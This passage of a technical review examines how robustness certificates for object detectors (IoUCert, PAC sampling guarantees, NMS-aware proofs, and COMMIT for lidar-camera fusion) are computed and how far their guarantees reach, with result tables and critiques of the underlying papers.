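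The table covers 50 images per network, all of which that network already handled correctly. It gives the number proved robust against brightness changes of size $\epsilon$ and the mean time per image over all 50.

| $\epsilon$ | SSD | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 (29 s) | 50 (4 s) | 50 (3 s) | 50 (10 s) |
| 0.05 | 45 (405 s) | 50 (13 s) | 50 (10 s) | 50 (108 s) |
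| 0.1 | 40 (731 s) | 47 (24 s) | 50 (20 s) | 50 (191 s) |
| 0.3 | 9 (458 s) | 28 (39 s) | 50 (56 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| 0.5 | 0 (222 s) | 4 (10 s) | 47 (90 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| 0.8 | 0 (11 s) | 0 (1 s) | 36 (106 s) | 23 (535 s) |
| 1.0 | 0 (6 s) | 0 (1 s) | 28 (104 s) | 12 (304 s) |

If $\epsilon$ uses the usual scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.1 means a shift of about 25 grey levels, compared with two in the earlier LARD experiment. The largest settings are probably unrealistic. With a real camera, a shift of 1.0 would turn every pixel white, and no detector could find a runway in the image. Since 28 images still pass at that setting, the test probably lets pixel values exceed white.

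Contrast results are similar or better at most perturbation sizes. At $\epsilon$ = 0.5, the SSD passes on 14 of 50 images, YOLOv2 on 36, and the two YOLOv3 models on 49 and 40. Every model fails on all 50 at $\epsilon$ = 1.0, perhaps because the perturbation set then includes a uniform image. In every motion blur test, across four angles, each YOLOv3 model passes on at least 43 of the 50 images.

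Of the 5,600 verification attempts, only three reached the time limit, all for the SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. The rest ended in either a proof or a finding that the detector can fail. So when the SSD passes on only 9 of the 50 images at $\epsilon$ = 0.3, it can fail on the other 41. A failed certificate from smoothing or from CROWN alone doesn't show that the detector can fail. Verification is also quick for detectors with obvious failures, because the verifier soon finds a counterexample.

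The 128 × 128 YOLOv3 is more accurate than the smaller version (98.8% mAP@50 against 86.6%) but fails more often under perturbation. The results aren't strictly comparable, because each model has its own 50 test images, and the researchers cropped the smaller images so that every runway was at least 10 pixels in size.

The strong results are limited to images with a single object, and the verifier considers only the highest-scoring box instead of the full NMS output. The samples are also small, so even 50 successes out of 50 show, with 95% confidence, only that more than 94% of the images the model gets right are robust.

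Brückner and colleagues vary a single quantity in each test, such as brightness, so an engineer could get fairly strong evidence by trying a thousand values in the same range. A proof adds certainty about the values in between. It would add far more for pixel noise, where trying every combination is impossible, but they don't test pixel noise.

### The cost of max pooling

The SSD and YOLOv3 models also differ from the standard architectures. Detectors normally shrink their internal images with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. If the possible ranges of two values overlap, a verifier can't tell which is larger and must approximate or split the problem into cases. Brückner and colleagues use average pooling instead, which is linear and needs no approximation.

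They measured the effect by training a max-pooling version of the 64 × 64 YOLOv3. It was slightly more accurate, with an mAP@50:95 of 41.7% against 40.9%, but much harder to verify:

| Perturbation | Average pooling: robust, timed out, mean time | Max pooling: robust, timed out, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.01 | 50, 0, 3 s | 50, 0, 113 s |
| Brightness 0.1 | 50, 0, 20 s | 41, 9, 970 s |
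| Brightness 0.3 | 50, 0, 56 s | 15, 33, 1,602 s |
| Contrast 0.3 | 50, 0, 39 s | 6, 44, 1,751 s |
| Motion blur 0.5, at 0° | 50, 0, 32 s | 49, 1, 637 s |

The time limit was 1,800 seconds, so the means for max pooling understate the work needed for a full answer. An engineer who wants to verify an existing detector with max pooling has to accept much smaller budgets or retrain the detector with average pooling. Retraining reduces accuracy only slightly in this example, but the certificate then applies only to the new network.

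### The competition's YOLO benchmark

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the simplified YOLOv2, a benchmark that the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed for the annual competition. The team replaced the original backbone with a much smaller one to make verification easier. They also trained the network on attacked images. For each colour image, the network outputs the positions, confidence scores and class scores of 845 candidate boxes, 21,125 numbers in total.

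The benchmark checks a weaker property than IoUCert's detection property. A test passes if at least one candidate box still predicts the same object with enough confidence under every allowed perturbation. As described, the test has no minimum IoU and is applied before NMS, so a pass does not rule out a displaced or extra box.

Most verifiers didn't attempt the YOLO benchmark. It was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half the participants voted to include in the regular track. Of the seven ranked tools, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list themselves as entering every benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, entered only the regular track, and the other four don't list YOLO among their entries. The overall ranking covers the regular track, so it gives little information about how well these tools verify detectors.

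The competition also shows that a proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the regular track, the organisers counted five wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. They also found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

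### Replacing worst-case limits with sampled ones

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a way to check properties on the same YOLO benchmark when ordinary bounds are impractical. Their tool trains a simpler model to approximate the detector, then measures the approximation error on 9,230 random perturbations for each property. It widens the simpler model's output range by this error and checks the property on the widened range. They tested three of the benchmark's 72 properties at a perturbation size of one grey level, and all three passed, taking 111 to 132 seconds each.

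With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations give outputs within the resulting limits. But these limits don't cover the worst case, and an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

Testing with random noise can greatly underestimate how far an attacker can move the edge of a predicted box. Suppose the edge's position depends equally and linearly on all 8,112 pixel values, and each value receives independent, uniform noise. Most of the noise cancels, so 99.9% of the edge's movements fall within about 3.3 standard deviations of the average. An attacker who changes every value by the maximum amount in the same direction moves the edge by 156 standard deviations. A real detector isn't linear, but random perturbations can similarly miss the coordinated changes that cause the most damage. Brückner and colleagues make the same basic objection to the probabilistic YOLO verifier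 by Liu and colleagues, whose certificates they call unsound.

### What limits the size of the detector

For the SSD, most of the time goes into propagating bounds through the network. The branch counts in IoUCert's results appear to be totals for all 50 images. If so, at a brightness change of 0.1, the SSD needs about 41 branches per image and each takes about 18 seconds, while the small YOLOv2 needs about 13 and each takes about 2 seconds. A larger network is therefore slower to verify, because each branch takes longer and the looser bounds require more branches.

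Better IoU bounds can't eliminate this computation. On the SSD at a brightness change of 0.05, IoUCert's tighter bounds reduced the number of cases from 1,236 to 1,192, but the mean time rose from 390 to 405 seconds because each IoU calculation took longer. The exact IoU bound made a large difference in Cohen and colleagues' method because it never split the problem. With branch and bound, a verifier can often compensate for a looser IoU bound by checking a few more cases.

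Doubling the width and height of the YOLOv3 input also raises the mean verification time at a brightness change of 0.1 from 20 to 191 seconds, with all 50 images passing at both sizes. If time kept growing at that rate, a 416 × 416 input would take more than two hours per image. This rough extrapolation suggests why the largest input in these exact proofs is 128 × 128.

Verification at these speeds is useful before deployment but too slow to use during a landing. A proof for 50 test images does not certify the next camera frame, which the detector itself can process without delay. Scenes with several objects add more cases, because a perturbation can change which boxes NMS keeps. Brückner and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

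## How do objectness scores and non-maximum suppression enter a certificate?

The exact proofs above cover only the highest-scoring box in an image with one object. With several objects, the final list of boxes depends on every comparison of scores or overlaps that NMS makes, and a tiny change to the image can reverse one of these comparisons.

### Two small changes that alter the list

In the street image, candidate D replaced candidate A after D's score rose from 0.25 to 0.95. A much smaller change is enough if the scores start close together. Suppose A scores 0.81 and D scores 0.80. If a perturbation swaps the two scores, NMS keeps D instead of A, and the pedestrian's IoU drops from 0.82 to 0.48, although neither box has moved.

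Suppose one pedestrian stands partly behind another, and the detector gives each a correct box, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The boxes are offset horizontally by 17.6 pixels, so their IoU is 0.39 and NMS with a threshold of 0.4 keeps both. If a perturbation moves one box 0.9 pixels towards the other, the IoU rises to 0.41. NMS then deletes the lower-scoring box, and the output misses a real pedestrian even though the network located both people to within a pixel.

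Deleting a box can also restore another box that it was suppressing, so a verifier can't always analyze each pair of boxes separately. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidate boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image, which gives more than 300 million pairs.

Median smoothing treats objectness scores and non-maximum suppression (NMS) as part of the function it smooths, so the certificate doesn't have to analyze them separately, but this takes about 2,000 runs per image. Methods that keep the original detector can either prove a property that doesn't depend on NMS or encode its rules in the proof.

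### A lower limit on one score

The simplest way to avoid NMS is to prove that one candidate keeps a high enough score and the right label. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, define this property for a version of the YOLOX detector that finds harbour walls in sonar images from underwater vehicles. Let $\bar x$ be the original image, $y^{\mathrm{obj}}$ the candidate's objectness score, $\xi$ the score threshold, and $y_p$ the class score of the true class $p$. The property is

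$$(1-\epsilon)\,\bar x\le x\le(1+\epsilon)\,\bar x\;\Longrightarrow\; y^{\mathrm{obj}}\ge\xi\ \text{ and }\ y_p>y_l\ \text{ for every other class } l,$$

where the condition on the left applies to every pixel value. The noise is proportional to brightness, so a black pixel can't change at all. Another version of the property allows only chosen horizontal lines to darken, which imitates the data lost when the sonar leaves the water in a storm.

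A lower bound on the objectness score certifies a detection against one cause of disappearance. If the bound is 0.42 and the threshold is 0.3, no allowed perturbation can remove the candidate by lowering its score. NMS might still delete the candidate in favour of another box. In the many versions of NMS that compare only boxes with the same label, that other box is also labelled "pedestrian", scores at least as high and overlaps the candidate strongly.

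We can also bound where that other box is. Suppose the candidate's IoU with the truth is always at least 0.82, and NMS deletes boxes at an IoU of 0.45 or more. By the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, the box that replaces the candidate has an IoU of at least 1 − 0.18 − 0.55 = 0.27 with the truth. Some box will therefore still overlap the pedestrian, but it may be badly displaced. This argument needs limits on the candidate's coordinates, which the ROSAR property doesn't include. Without them, the candidate could keep its score and label while moving to another part of the image.

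Aubard and colleagues tested their properties but didn't prove them, because exact verification of a network this large was infeasible with their resources. They used a gradient attack and counted a property as satisfied if the attack found no counterexample within two minutes, so a stronger attack might still find one.

### Keeping every box that could score highest

Brückner and colleagues avoid NMS differently, by using the fact that it always keeps the highest-scoring box. When score intervals overlap and more than one box could score highest, IoUCert keeps every box whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit among all the scores.

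For the earlier pair of score intervals, [0.5, 0.9] and [0.7, 0.8], the highest lower limit is 0.7. Both upper limits exceed it, so IoUCert keeps both boxes. It would discard a third box with the interval [0.3, 0.65], which always scores below the second. The top score lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so at least one box always passes a score threshold of 0.15. The proof doesn't depend on which box ranks first.

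IoUCert returns "robust" if every box it kept has the right label and a high enough worst-case IoU, and the top score stays above the threshold. It returns "non-robust" if none of the boxes can reach the required IoU, none has the right label, or the top score is always too low. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and branch and bound divides the problem. For example, IoUCert may have kept two boxes, with worst-case IoUs of 0.7 and 0.4. Splitting the brightness range might then show that the box with 0.4 never scores highest.

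Comparing score intervals ignores how the scores change together. If a brightness change raises and lowers two boxes' scores together, one box may always score 0.05 higher than the other even though their intervals overlap. IoUCert would keep both boxes. A verifier could instead bound the difference between the two scores, as it does with a classifier's margin, but this would require an extra calculation for each pair of boxes.

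### Does the single-object simplification lose generality?

Brückner and colleagues claim that when an image contains one object, a simplified detector that looks only at the highest-scoring box loses no generality. Their definition of a correct output requires a single box. If full NMS gives a correct output, that box must be the highest-scoring one, so the simplified detector is correct too. They conclude that the simplified detector is at least as accurate as the full one.

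That conclusion is right, but a certificate for the full detector needs the reverse, that the full detector is correct whenever the simplified one is. This does not always hold. Suppose the runway's box scores 0.90 and a box around a nearby road scores 0.10, below the threshold of 0.15. If a perturbation raises the road's score to 0.30, full NMS returns two boxes, which is wrong under the paper's definition. IoUCert can still return "robust" because it checks only the runway's box. This case appears in the paper's proof, where a wrong output with several boxes may become correct when only the top one remains.

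The simplification is harmless if the deployed detector also returns only its top box, as their SSD does. With full NMS, the certificate still proves the basic detection property, because a correct top box always reaches the final list. But it doesn't rule out extra boxes, and it doesn't extend to several objects, since the top box usually matches only one of them.

### Estimating the range of the raw outputs

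To cover several objects, Liu and colleagues encode NMS itself. They work with the original YOLO network but replace exact bound propagation with sampling. They require the basic detection property to hold for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of randomly drawn perturbed images, rather than for every perturbed image. The method must establish this with confidence $1-\beta$, which makes it a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

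The method first estimates how much each raw output can change. It runs the detector on 30,000 random perturbations and records the largest change in each output. It then draws 5,000 new perturbations and finds the smallest single factor by which it must multiply all the recorded changes to cover the new outputs.

Suppose the left edge moves by at most 2 pixels and the score by at most 0.05 in the first set. In the second set, the edge again moves by at most 2 pixels, but the score once moves by 0.055. The factor is therefore 0.055/0.05 = 1.1, and multiplying both limits by it gives an output region in which the edge can move by up to 2.2 pixels and the score by up to 0.055.

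The guarantee depends only on the size of the second set, which must satisfy

$$N_2\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha}+2+\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, the three terms are 921.0, 2 and 1,059.7, so 1,983 samples are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99% of random perturbations give outputs inside the region.

The number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula because the second set determines only one number, the common factor. If the method fitted a separate limit for each of the 25,200 candidates, it would need about 11.6 million samples under the corresponding formula, even with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ relaxed to 0.02.

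The formula is also conservative. If more than 1% of perturbations needed a larger factor, the chance of $N_2$ independent samples all missing them would be below $0.99^{N_2}$, which falls under 1% at 459 samples. By the same argument, the method's 5,000 samples give a region covering about 99.9% of random perturbations, with 99% confidence.

### When a good box can only lose to another good box

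The next step is to prove that NMS returns a good box for every output in the region. Liu and colleagues describe NMS with three rules, where $\iota$ is the score threshold and $\eta$ the overlap threshold:

- Every box in the final list scores at least $\iota$.
- If a box scores at least $\iota$ but isn't in the list, the list contains a box with the same label, at least the same score and an IoU of at least $\eta$ with it.
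- Two boxes in the list with the same label have an IoU below $\eta$.

A box counts as good if it has the right label and an IoU of at least $\tau$ with the ground truth. A candidate belongs to the safe set if, throughout the output region, it is good, it scores at least $\iota$, and no box with the right label but an IoU below $\tau$ could suppress it.

If the safe set contains at least one candidate, the detector passes. For any output in the region, either that candidate reaches the final list, or the list contains a box that suppressed it. The second rule ensures that the suppressing box has the same label, and the definition of the safe set ensures that it isn't a bad box. So the list always contains a good box, and the proof doesn't require identifying which one.

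Return to the street image, with $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\eta$ = 0.45, and assume for simplicity that only the scores change:

| Candidate | IoU with the truth | Range of scores | Possible suppressors | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.93 | B (good), D (bad) | no |
| B | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.90 | A (good) | yes |
| D | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.88 | A (good) | no, because it is bad |

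D can outscore A and delete it. But D's IoU with B is only 0.41, so D can't delete B, and B's only possible suppressor is A. The pedestrian therefore always has a good box. IoUCert's rule couldn't prove this, because D might score highest. (The list may also contain D as an extra box, which this property allows.)

The test is sound, but it is incomplete because it requires a single candidate to stay good throughout the region. If A were good for half of the outputs and B for the other half, the safe set could be empty even though NMS always returned a good box.

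### Solving for the worst case

For each candidate, the method calculates the lowest IoU with the ground truth that the candidate can have and the lowest that any possible suppressor can have. The smaller of the two is the IoU that the candidate guarantees. The highest guaranteed IoU over all candidates is the certified lower bound for the object.

A mixed-integer program finds these values. Its variables include the raw outputs, each limited to its range. Binary variables represent the minima and maxima in the IoU formula, and products of widths and heights make some of the constraints quadratic. The solver avoids dividing by the union by testing whether the intersection minus $\tau$ times the union can be negative. It then adjusts $\tau$ by bisection until the answer is accurate to 0.00001.

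The program avoids sending most of the 300 million pairs to the solver by skipping boxes that can't have the right label, can't score highly enough or can't overlap the candidate enough to suppress it. Verifying one object against all the candidates takes 4.9 seconds on average.

The printed pseudocode is incomplete here because it checks a candidate only against suppressors whose label is uncertain, so it would skip D if D were always labelled "pedestrian". The definition of the safe set and the proof both include such boxes, and a correct implementation must too.

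### Removing outputs that the network can't produce

If the safe set is empty, the solver finds a point in the region that violates the property and returns it as an output. The network may never produce this output, since the region lets each output value vary separately. The refinement step estimates the distance from this output to the nearest one the network can produce, then removes a ball of that radius from the region before the solver tries again.

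The distance to the nearest sampled output would be too large a radius, because in a space with so many dimensions the samples can all lie far from an output that the network can produce. The method therefore measures how the network's own outputs are spread. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, it finds the nearest distance $B'$ and the farthest distance $A'$ to ten others, and takes $C$ as the largest value of $B'/(A'-B')$. If the nearest and farthest of 2,000 new samples are at distances $B$ and $A$ from the suspect output, the radius is

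$$d=\max\left\{\frac{B-C(A-B)}{1+2C},\,0\right\}.$$

For example, with $C$ = 2, $B$ = 20 and $A$ = 22, the radius is 3.2 instead of 20. With high confidence, the removed ball contains at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the network's outputs.

Each refinement allows more exceptions and lowers the confidence, so Liu and colleagues use only one. With $\alpha$ = $\beta$ = 0.0099, the final guarantee covers at least 98% of random perturbations with 98% confidence. Computing this guarantee takes 37,000 detector runs per object: 30,000 for the initial ranges, 5,000 for the common factor and 2,000 for the refinement. These runs happen before deployment, so they don't slow the detector down.

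### Results on eight YOLO models

The experiments use medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO validation images with 527 objects. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount of up to one or two grey levels. Liu and colleagues avoided larger changes because these made counterexamples easy to find.

The certificates were checked by testing each object with a million new random perturbations. The counts below are for $\tau$ = 0.5 and are calculated from the reported percentages.

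| Model | Noise, in grey levels | Passed every random test | Certified | Certified but failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 374 | 360 | 2 |
| YOLOv3 | 2 | 365 | 313 | 0 |
| YOLOv5x | 1 | 387 | 368 | 1 |
| YOLOv5x | 2 | 372 | 338 | 1 |
| YOLOv8x | 1 | 385 | 366 | 0 |
| YOLOv8x | 2 | 370 | 333 | 1 |
| YOLO11x | 1 | 390 | 374 | 4 |
| YOLO11x | 2 | 379 | 325 | 2 |

The method certifies between 59% and 71% of the objects across all eight models. The few test failures don't contradict the guarantee, because a single failure in a million perturbations is enough to fail the test, while the guarantee allows up to 2% of perturbations to fail.

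The results for IoU are harder to interpret. At $\tau$ = 0.5, the average gap between the certified lower limit and the lowest IoU found by a gradient attack is 0.42 to 0.53, depending on the model and noise level. The gap is 0.47 to 0.62 for a simpler sampling method that uses a million samples and gives a weaker guarantee. Liu and colleagues take their smaller gap to mean that their limits are tighter.

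But these are absolute differences, so they don't show which value is lower. A limit based on random samples isn't guaranteed to hold against an attack. If the attack's IoU is below the "lower limit", a looser limit would be closer to the attack's IoU and look better on this measure. A separate test with different NMS thresholds gives much smaller gaps, about 0.07 to 0.16, and the paper doesn't explain why.

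The paper's comparison with randomized smoothing also needs care, because its estimate of about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255 is based on noise with a standard deviation of only a sixth of the radius. Chiang and colleagues used noise of about 0.7 times the radius and needed 2,000 samples.

Changing the NMS step adapts the method to other errors. To rule out invented objects, for example, the program checks that every possible output box has enough IoU with some real object. In a small test on ten images with three kinds of noise, this check certified 86% to 92% of the robust cases and made no false certifications. The definition of a wrong label is less convincing, because it treats any output box that overlaps a real object of another class strongly enough as mislabelled. A correct box around a motorcycle could therefore count as a mislabelled rider.

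### What does a 98% guarantee prove?

Brückner and colleagues, who call the certificates of Liu and colleagues unsound, add that this is so "even for small models".

The YOLO certificates do not establish soundness if soundness means that no counterexample exists anywhere in the perturbation set. They allow up to 2% of the perturbations to make the object disappear, and an attacker needs only one of them. Even a guarantee for all but a billionth of the perturbations might not stop an attack, because the coordinated changes an attacker makes can be far rarer than that in random noise. For example, an image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million colour values. An attack might work whenever at least 51% of them change in the harmful direction, but the chance that random noise does this is less than 1 in $10^{100}$.

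The criticism is less fair to the work on small models. Liu and colleagues also give a refinement step that uses deterministic bounds instead of samples, and they apply it to the small runway network of Noémie Cohen and colleagues. They call this analysis sound formal verification, and Brückner and colleagues don't explain why they disagree.

For full-size detectors, the defence is that no stronger guarantee is feasible. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation through a large YOLO network could need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They also argue that ordinary sensor noise matters more in practice than a worst-case attack, and that demanding complete robustness often makes a network much less accurate. The defence is reasonable if the sampled noise resembles the camera's. However, their main tests change each pixel value by an independent, uniformly random amount, which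 doesn't represent glare, blur or a dirty lens. The theory allows any distribution from which independent samples can be drawn, so an engineer could use a more realistic one, but the guarantee would apply only to that distribution.

Neither "unsound" nor "certified robust" alone describes both what the certificates prove and their exceptions. Deterministic proofs have the rounding problem mentioned earlier, but that gap is much smaller than leaving out 2% of the perturbations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the rounding problem affects all the leading verifiers they know of.

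Probability can also enter through the choice of input images. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) samples images for a classifier and runs a local robustness check on each. If that check is a sound verifier, the proof for each sampled image covers every perturbation, and only the generalization to other images is probabilistic. This is a better use of sampling for protection against attackers, but it requires an exact verifier that can handle the detector.

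### Are detectors without NMS easier to certify?

A certificate is simpler for a detector without NMS, such as a DETR-style model or YOLO26, if the detector only applies a score threshold to its output. A candidate with a high enough score, the right label and enough worst-case IoU must appear in the final list, since no other box can suppress it. The swap between 0.81 and 0.80 and the change in overlap from 0.39 to 0.41 no longer matter.

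If a detector has no non-maximum suppression and a perturbation makes it output two boxes for one pedestrian, both remain. A certificate against extra boxes would have to show that every other candidate scores below the threshold or matches a different object. The network has to learn to suppress duplicates itself, which moves some of the difficulty of certification from the post-processing into the network's layers.

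In DETR-style models, those layers include attention, which combines values from different parts of an image using weights that also depend on the image. Suppose an attention layer gives weight $w$ to the value 10 and weight $1-w$ to the value 20, with $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The result lies between 14 and 16. If a verifier bounds the two weights separately, it ignores that they add up to 1 and gets a range from 12 to 18, three times as wide. In a real network, the values are uncertain as well, and the weights come from exponentials and a division, which the verifier must also approximate.

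Some verifiers can process attention layers. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams both list transformers, which are built around attention, among the architectures they support. Their bounds may still not be tight enough for a full detector. Detectors that keep NMS can also have this problem, since *YOLOv12* (Tian, Ye and Doermann, 2025) builds a YOLO detector around attention.

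A convolutional detector that needs neither NMS nor attention is therefore probably the most promising design for exact verification. Sampling methods depend less on the choice of layers, because they only run the network and record its outputs. Without NMS, the method of Liu and colleagues could drop its check for suppressors, but its guarantee would still not cover some perturbations.

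## Do certificates extend to 3D detection and to physical changes in the scene?

In the certificates described so far, every object stays where it is and only the pixel values change. On a road, the car ahead can also turn or brake. A single angle or distance describes such a movement, but the movement alters many pixels by large amounts.

### Why a norm ball doesn't fit a moving object

Suppose the pedestrian in the street image, who is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, moves one pixel to the right. One column of 100 pixels changes from coat to background, and another from background to coat. If coat and background differ by half the brightness scale, the 600 colour values in these 200 pixels change by 0.5 each, and the image changes by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{600\times0.25}$, or about 12.2.

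A radius of 12.2 is 34 times the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified. A ball of that radius also contains every change of up to four grey levels to each value in a 416 × 416 image, so a certificate for the whole ball would have to cover far more than one small step.

It makes more sense to certify a range of the parameter. For some changes, we can smooth over the parameter. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value and then 0.05 is the same as adding 0.15, if we ignore clipping at black and white, so we can run the model on copies of the image with random brightness shifts instead of random pixel noise. An attacker's shift of 0.1 covers a distance of 72 in pixel space, but it is half a standard deviation if the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2. The limits on the median are then the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles.

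Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, calls this approach transformation-specific smoothing and reports 70.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against brightness changes of up to 40%. The approach doesn't extend to a turning car. A photograph of the car from behind doesn't show the side that comes into view as the car turns, so no formula can produce the new image from the old one.

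### Splitting the range into small cells

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by rendering the scene in a simulator. It certifies detectors that combine a camera image with a point cloud from lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. In the tests, the car in front either turns by up to 30° in each direction or stands anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away.

They split the range of angles into 600 cells of 0.1° and the range of distances into 500 cells of 1 cm. For each cell, they render the scene at one end and apply median smoothing, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_x$ on the pixel values and $\sigma_p$ on the point coordinates. The certificate must reach every other scene in the cell. If these differ from the rendered one by at most $M_x$ in the image and $M_p$ in the point cloud, the percentile lemma holds with $\epsilon/\sigma$ replaced by

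$$r=\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}.$$

If the laser hits the car at 1,000 points and the car moves 1 cm, the point cloud moves by $0.01\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.32 m, in L2 distance. If the image also changes by 0.2 and both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, $r$ is 0.75, and the limits on the median are the 22.7th and 77.3rd percentiles. The worst limit over all the cells holds for the whole range.

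The cells have to be small. Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 noisy samples per cell and aim for 95% confidence over the whole range. With those settings, there is no finite upper limit once $r$ exceeds about 2.35, which in this example would happen with cells just over 3 cm.

For the angles alone, this takes 600,000 detector runs per scene. These runs happen before deployment, but the deployed detector still has to process many noisy copies of every frame. Certifying every combination of angle and distance would take 300,000 cells and 300 million runs per scene. Huang and colleagues certify the two separately, so their results don't cover a car that turns while it brakes.

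The proof also assumes that no two scenes within a cell differ by more than the scenes at its two ends. Huang and colleagues say this is hard to prove. They check it on randomly chosen pairs of images from six of their 15 starting positions, but they don't show a similar check for point clouds, where the assumption seems more likely to fail. For example, a laser beam might hit the car's mirror at both ends of a cell but miss it in between and hit a wall 20 metres further on.

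### Overlap in three dimensions

A 3D box has seven parameters: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its rotation about the vertical axis. In 3D, IoU is the shared volume divided by the combined volume, so an error along the third axis lowers it further. If a box is the right size but is shifted along each axis by a tenth of its length on that axis, the IoU is 0.68 in two dimensions and 0.57 in three.

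Because boxes can rotate, we also can't find the worst case by checking only the limits of each parameter. Suppose the predicted box for a car 4 m long and 2 m wide has the right centre and size, but its angle is wrong by between 80° and 100°. The IoU is lowest at 90°, in the middle of that range.

Huang and colleagues therefore use a looser bound. They compute the smallest possible vertical overlap separately, then draw a convex outline on the ground around every position the predicted box could occupy. They count any part of the outline outside the true box as possible lost overlap. They use the smallest possible box to bound the intersection and the largest to bound the union.

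The bound is loose because the outline includes the area that the box might cover on all four sides, but a box can't stick out on opposite sides at once unless it is too big. Suppose the size, height and angle are exact for the same car, but the centre is uncertain by 0.25 m in each horizontal direction. The true worst-case IoU is 0.70. The outline measures 4.5 by 2.5 m, which is 3.25 m² more than the car's 8 m². The bound on the intersection is therefore 8 − 3.25 = 4.75 m², which gives an IoU of 4.75/11.25 = 0.42. The box would fail to get a certificate at an IoU threshold of 0.5, even though its IoU is always at least 0.70.

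When the car moves, its ground-truth box moves with it. The proofs for 2D images keep that box fixed, but a certificate here has to compare each prediction with the car's position at that moment. Otherwise, a detector that followed the car perfectly would seem to fail. The printed algorithm doesn't specify which ground-truth box to use in each cell or allow for movement within the cell, but the cells are so small that this hardly matters. If a 4 m long car moves 1 cm, its box has an IoU of 0.995 with its old position, so by the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, the correction is at most 0.005.

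Whether an IoU threshold of 0.5 is demanding depends on how the car moves. If the car moves 1.5 m further away and the predicted box stays where it was, the IoU falls to 0.45. If the car instead turns by 30° and the box doesn't change, the IoU is still 0.62. A detector could therefore pass the whole rotation test even if its predicted box never turned with the car.

### What COMMIT certifies

The test set has 62 scenes for each kind of movement, all from one town in the CARLA driving simulator. The scenes include three car colours, with or without buildings and pedestrians. The images are only 64 × 87 pixels. Huang and colleagues compare two fusion detectors, CLOCs and FocalsConv, with MonoCon, which uses only a camera, and SECOND, which uses only lidar. All four find the car in every scene when nothing moves.

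In each cell of the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of scenes in which the detector's confidence provably stays at 0.8 or higher. The number after the slash is the percentage in which the IoU provably stays above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn up to 10° | Turn up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 64.5 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 0 |
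| SECOND | lidar | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 67.7 / 79.0 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper's introduction reports 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified IoU under rotation, but these figures come from two different detectors. FocalsConv has certified confidence in every scene but no certified boxes. CLOCs has certified boxes in 53.2% of scenes and certified confidence in 50.0%. A useful certificate needs both in the same scene. Based on these percentages, CLOCs could have both in 3% to 50% of scenes.

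Combining sensors doesn't always help. CLOCs performs best over the full range of distances, but FocalsConv does worse than the camera alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv may depend heavily on image features, and conclude that how a detector combines its sensors matters.

SECOND's 0% results for confidence depend on the score threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, its confidence is certified in 62.9% of scenes for turns of up to 30°. Its IoU results are less reliable because two tables contradict each other. For turns of up to 10°, one shows 100% certified for the full set of 62 scenes, while the other shows no certified boxes in 15 of those scenes.

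Huang and colleagues also tested the smoothed detectors at steps of 0.01°. Because only one parameter varies, this test comes close to trying every possible attack, so it shows how loose the certificates are much better than the attack on smoothed YOLOv3 did. For CLOCs and turns of up to 30°, the confidence held in 50.0% of scenes, the same as the certified figure. The IoU stayed above 0.5 in 98.4% of scenes, compared with the certified 53.2%. Most of that gap is probably due to the bounds on the box, not the detector.

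The stated 95% confidence also needs a correction for boxes. The printed algorithm divides the 5% chance of error among the cells, but each cell has 14 limits, two for each parameter of the box, so the union bound guarantees only 30% confidence that all the limits hold. Dividing the 5% among all 8,400 limits would fix this and widen them only slightly.

### Lidar and bird's-eye-view detectors since 2025

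Two searches of preprints from January 2025 onwards found no new certificate for lidar detectors or for bird's-eye-view detectors, which combine several camera images into a top-down map of the scene, though one may exist elsewhere. PointGuard, an earlier certificate cited in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), covers point cloud classification, not detection.

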